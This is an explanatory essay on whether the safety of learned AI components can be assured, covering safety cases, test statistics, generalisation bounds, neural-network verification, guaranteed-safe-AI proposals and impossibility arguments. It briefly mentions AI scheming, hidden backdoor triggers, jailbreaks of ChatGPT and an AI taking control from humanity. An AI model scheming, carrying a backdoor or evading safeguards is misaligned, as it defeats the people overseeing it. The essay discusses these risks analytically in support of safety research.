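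Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. When there is no correct answer to measure against, a template may support a comparative claim, such as that an AI system for assessing government tenders is no worse than the existing process. Such a comparison has the weakness of the human benchmark, because many of the existing systems, they note, never went through formal certification. The templates may make safety cases easier to compare and update, but a well-organised case can still rest on poor evidence.

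Clean test records are also harder to interpret for these models. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and fail every time. If real attempts resembled the tests, the success rate would be below 0.1%. But attackers look for whatever the testers missed and share the methods that work, so their attempts are neither independent nor a random sample. Even a rate of 0.1% would allow 1,000 successes in a million attempts.

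In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system, because AI can now generate a coherent document and companies are in a hurry to release models. They propose that the person who reads the safety case and approves the release should have to explain its argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge the argument and revise it. This person would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

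They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. Working through the case led them to change the design and the safety argument, which is some sign that the method is useful. However, they haven't yet tried their tests of a decision-maker's understanding on anyone, so they can't say whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions.

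The fictional company also needed evidence that it couldn't produce itself. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that they could include in their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide these. A real robotics company in the same position could test the agent's code and supervise its work, but would have to take much of the model's behaviour on trust.

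## Can the safety of a learned component be guaranteed in theory?

A mathematical proof would let the robotics company take less on trust, because people can check a proof without relying on whoever wrote it. But "guaranteed safe" can mean at least three things. It can mean absolute safety, where harm is impossible, which engineers don't achieve with any machine. It can mean that harm is provably rare under certain assumptions, such as that future cases resemble the tested ones. Or it can mean that a stated property always holds in a mathematical model of the world, for example that a simulated shuttle never touches a simulated pedestrian.

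### Bounds from the training examples

The limit of 3 / n on a failure rate requires test cases that were not used in training. A generalisation bound instead uses the training examples, and limits how far a model's expected loss can exceed its average loss on them. Such bounds are harder to obtain because training selects whichever model does best on those examples, and that model may have done best by chance.

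The simplest one applies when training chooses from a finite set of possible models, H. Let |H| be the number of models in the set, n the number of training examples and δ (delta) the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the set satisfies

R(h) − R_emp(h) ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof starts with one model chosen in advance. The chance that its average loss on n independent examples is more than g below its expected loss is at most e^(−2ng²). With |H| models, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most |H| × e^(−2ng²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for g gives the bound.

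Suppose that a million bits describe the invented shuttle's detector and that its developers trained it on a million images. There are 2^1,000,000 possible models, so ln|H| is about 693,147. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the gap is at most

√(693,150 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.59

Even if the detector makes no mistakes on its training images, the bound allows it to be wrong on 59% of new ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. The bound is this loose partly because a million bits can store a separate yes-or-no answer for each of a million images, and a model that had done only that would have learned nothing about the next image. The developers would need about 3.5 billion training images to reduce the allowed gap between the error rates on training and new images to one percentage point.

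The bound improves quickly when there are fewer models to choose from:

| Models that the developers choose from, with a million images | Largest gap at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One model, fixed before anyone sees the images | 0.0012 |
| 20 models | 0.0017 |
| All models that 10,000 bits can describe | 0.059 |
| All models that a million bits can describe | 0.59 |

The third row shows the idea behind one family of tighter modern bounds. If the developers can compress the trained detector to 10,000 bits with a scheme they fixed before training, they can count only those bits. For another family, called PAC-Bayes bounds, the developers choose a probability distribution over models in advance, and the gap depends on how far training moves away from that distribution. Researchers have used such methods to obtain limits that beat guessing for real neural networks, although these limits are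 often well above the error measured on a test set.

These bounds don't help much with rare dangers because they limit the average loss. If the detector missed every person, its average loss would rise by only 0.0001, which is less than the smallest gap in the table. The developers would therefore have to apply the bound only to images that contain people.

All these bounds also assume that the training examples are a random sample of the cases the detector will meet. Some newer versions allow the two to differ, but only under an assumption about how much. The National Academies note that such statistical guarantees rest on assumptions "that are violated in practice". They also contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems may need. The two figures don't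 measure quite the same thing, since one misread photograph needn't cause a failure, but the Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A formal verifier takes a trained network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some range, including untested inputs, so it doesn't need a random sample.

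Consider a toy detector that sees only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. It calculates

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = a − 2b

and reports a person if the score s is at least 0.2. For an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so s is 0.7 and the detector reports a person. Its developers want to prove that it would still do so if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.1.

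The quick method computes the range of each quantity in turn. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so a is at least 0.7 and b is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is below 0.2 and so too low to complete the proof. The bound is too pessimistic because the smallest a requires x₁ to be 0.4, while the largest b requires it to be 0.6.

An exact method treats the two possibilities for b separately:

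- If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁, which is never below 3 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, b is 0 and the score equals a, which is at least 0.7.

The score is at least 0.3 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many images. The property wouldn't hold for changes of up to 0.15. With x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.25, the score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the detector reports a clear path. A verifier is also useful when it finds such a counterexample.

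Real networks contain thousands or millions of units like b. Each unit that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give about 10¹⁵ cases and 300 give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many cases are impossible or easy to dismiss, but exact checking of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools first calculate ranges with a quick method and split cases only where those ranges are too loose.

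Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Since nobody usually knows the right answer beforehand, a tool that claims a property is false has to produce an input that breaks it. The networks varied greatly in size:

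| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying photographs with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks that the organisers set, and being listed doesn't mean that any tool proved the property. Some tasks for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change, which makes the property much easier to prove than when all of them can change. Fewer than half of the participants voted to put that network in the main part of the competition. Large language models can be more than a thousand times larger than that network.

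### From pixels to pedestrians

For image classifiers, the usual property is that no small change to the pixels alters the output. This doesn't show that the detector misses no pedestrian, which is what the shuttle's town wants to know. The useless detector that always reports a clear path has the property, because its output never changes. The competition's vision transformers are a less extreme case, since they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved was that their answers would stay the same after a change of one brightness step out of 255 in every pixel.

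Proofs that cover only small pixel changes also miss the changes that matter most on a street. When a pedestrian opens an umbrella or takes one step to the left, many pixels change a lot. The National Academies point out that every camera image is quite far from every other when measured in raw pixels. If engineers proved that the shuttle's detector was stable around each of 10,000 test images, the proofs would cover 10,000 tiny regions, and the next image from the road would probably fall outside all of them.

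A verifier can check that a detector misses no pedestrian only if developers give it a mathematical rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If they had a reliable rule, they wouldn't need a learned detector.

One way to narrow this gap is to describe images by something more meaningful than pixels. In another of the competition's tasks, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the distance given to the generator. This is much nearer to what a driver cares about. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a learned component that may never produce some conditions, such as fog.

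Some of the same tools can also verify a network that steers or brakes a machine, together with equations for how the machine moves. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. The property then concerns how the car moves on the road, as the equations describe it.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

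For the hypothetical shuttle, the specification could be that it must have stopped before it touches anyone. In the world model, the shuttle travels at 8 metres per second, reacts within half a second and then needs 2.5 seconds and 10 metres to stop, while people move in any direction at no more than 3 metres per second. In the three seconds from detection to standstill, the shuttle covers 4 + 10 = 14 metres and a person running towards it covers at most 9. If the shuttle always detects people while they are still at least 23 metres away and triggers a stop at once, it will be stationary before they meet.

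This proof doesn't require predicting where pedestrians will go, because it covers every path they could take at that speed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach to human behaviour, which they doubt anyone could model both accurately and intelligibly. But a cyclist riding towards the shuttle at 6 metres per second would need 32 metres rather than 23, and a child who steps out from behind a van 5 metres away would not have been visible at 23 metres. The proof also assumes that the detector works, but whether it does was the original question.

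Their main argument is that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas engineers with a deeper theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, though not necessarily of proof, since engineers still test materials and add safety factors in case the theory is wrong.

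They rank ways of checking a system from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and they think a strong guarantee requires at least level 8. Producing proofs takes scarce expertise, but they expect AI to do much of the work. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one, and a program that checks proofs may need only a few hundred lines of code.

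### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics reply that the verifier is the easy part, because a proof applies to a mathematical model but the shuttle drives on a real street. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this objection about biology, arguing that the necessary proofs are far beyond the state of the art. The speaker doubts that scientists know enough about human DNA and RNA, let alone the chemistry involved, to produce them.

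The objection is more serious for some properties than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA-synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the software only has to compare sequences, and engineers could plausibly verify that it does so correctly. If it means anything that would make people ill, they would need a model of the human body. Similarly, a rule about a chatbot's format is easy to state precisely, but whether its advice harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

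Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their simplest illustration, the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The shuttle makes a million decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, this guarantees only a 37% chance of a year without a violation. For a 99% chance, ε has to be about one in 100 million. These percentages are lower limits, since many errors in the model would do no harm. But by the 3 / n rule, showing that ε is that small would take about 300 million decisions without a model error, or 300 years on this route. The proof means that the world model has to be tested statistically instead of the detector. That can still be progress if the model is simple,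 because an assumption about top running speed is easier to investigate than a million bits of learned behaviour.

However, if the model is so cautious that pedestrians could appear anywhere at any moment, no moving shuttle could be proved safe.

They also argue that an AI able to take control from humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a verifier's model has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one. The AI's knowledge could also be spread across billions of numbers that no person could read as a model. And much of the harm that people worry about, such as the shuttle running someone over, takes no such skill.

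The best reply from advocates of such guarantees is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Someone who spends a year testing with pedestrian dummies also makes assumptions about real pedestrians, and a written world model at least lets others challenge its assumptions. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be good enough to support a strong guarantee. A certificate labelled "proof" may also discourage people from checking the model's assumptions.

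The main public programme in this area has narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding it in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents produce formal models and proofs. Ammann attributes the changes to politics and the rapid progress of AI, so they aren't evidence that the mathematics failed.

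The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model can be small. In an earlier American project, formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann also wants to verify physical systems that have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. For the shuttle, engineers might leave the detector unverified and prove that whenever the bumper senses contact, the brakes engage and stay on. That rule is short enough to write on one line, though they would still have to test the sensor and the brakes.

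Another approach is to train a network to propose a certificate along with the controller. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property. For example, if some quantity, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, always falls, however a system moves, the system must settle down. Finding a suitable quantity can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. As Ammann acknowledges, the more of this work machines do, the more depends on whether people have chosen the right specification and assumptions. Someone who receives a certificate also needs a reason to believe that it belongs to the system they have.

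### The problem of induction

Other arguments aim to show that nobody could guarantee the safety of a learned system, however good the tools. The oldest comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that past observations never logically entail anything about the future. Fauriat retells Bertrand Russell's version, using a turkey that is fed every morning. Each meal gives the turkey more reason to expect another, so it is most confident on the day before the holiday for which the farmer kills it. The turkey's statistics were correct, but its model had no category for holidays, which is another example of ontological uncertainty.

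Hume's argument applies to every conclusion drawn from experience, including those about neural networks, bridges and brakes. It therefore rules out an absolute guarantee of safety for any of them, and gives no reason to treat a learned component differently from a brake. It does not affect conditional claims. For example, "If future encounters are drawn in the same way as the tested ones, the miss rate is probably below 0.4%" remains true whatever happens next.

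It also does not affect the proof about the two-pixel detector, which is arithmetic. But we rely on induction when we claim that the computer will carry out that arithmetic correctly, or that the camera's pixels will stay within the stated range. Fauriat likewise points out that the conclusions of any deduction hold only if the description of the problem is correct.

The turkey lacked information from outside its record of meals, such as the farmer's calendar. Engineers can often get such information. In the fenced depot, they can inspect the fence rather than infer from an uneventful year that no children will appear. A fence can fail too, but that is an ordinary risk they can estimate and reduce.

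### No-free-lunch theorems

A more mathematical argument uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s. Roughly, if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training set.

A small example shows why. Three pixels that are each black or white can form eight images. Suppose each image is labelled either "person" or "clear", and the training set contains the correct labels for five of them. The other three can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all of which fit the training set. For each unseen image, the label is "person" in four of these labellings and "clear" in the other four. Averaged over all eight, any method gets 1.5 of the three images right, the same as guessing.

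The theorem covers every learning method, but only on average over all possible labellings, and nearly all of those are chaotic. In a typical one, moving a person one pixel to the left in an image would be as likely as not to change the label from "person" to "empty road". Real streets have regularities that a developer can choose a method to exploit. The theorem does show that no method works without some inductive bias, so a supplier who promises safe learning for any task is promising too much.

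The theorem matters even less for one fixed detector, because it concerns what training can be expected to produce before anyone has checked the result. If the labels were chaotic, a trained detector would be wrong on about half of the new images in a test, and its developers would soon notice. If the shuttle's detector instead misses nothing in 750 random encounters, the 3 / n limit applies under its usual assumptions, whichever labelling is true.

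### Undecidability

The last argument comes from computer science, where Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to essentially any question about what a program does, rather than how its code is written.

To see why, suppose someone has a perfect checker, which correctly classifies any program as "safe" or "harmful". A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the result is "safe", the program does something harmful, and if the result is "harmful", it stops without doing any harm. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

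This proves that no single method gives the right answer for all programs, including ones that can run forever with unlimited memory, but it may still be possible to check a particular program. The shuttle's detector takes one image, performs a fixed list of calculations and stops. It can't run a checker on itself. It also has finitely many possible inputs, so engineers could in principle try them all.

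In practice, it isn't possible to test every image. Even a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ images, and testing them at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce. The two-pixel proof, for example, covered infinitely many images by checking two cases.

Undecidability matters more for AI agents that write and run new programs, but a safeguard can still block any program that has not been proved safe. It will block some harmless programs, perhaps many, but it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Engineers can also design programs to be easy to verify instead of trying to analyse arbitrary ones.

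A more recent result concerns very capable systems. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human capability. A system can avoid the conflict by sometimes being less capable than a person, for example because it declines to answer. "Safe" also has an unusual meaning here, since many false claims are harmless and a true one, such as a working recipe for a poison, may help to kill someone. The result casts doubt on any promise of a machine that is infallible and at least as good as people at everything, but it doesn't apply to a detector that only looks for people in a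 shuttle's path.

Safety is harder to guarantee for a system that keeps changing than for a fixed one. If engineers add one test with each new version of a program, version 5 has to pass tests 1 to 5. But version 5 might fail only test 6, version 6 only test 7, and so on, so that each version passes all its required tests but still has a fault. No fixed schedule of tests can rule this out for an endless series of versions, although a separate proof for each version could.

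Delseny and colleagues study certification only for components that finish learning before they enter service, which they consider a reasonable first step. The shuttle's operator can follow the same restriction by freezing the detector and having the engineers recheck old proofs about its outputs before applying them to a new version.
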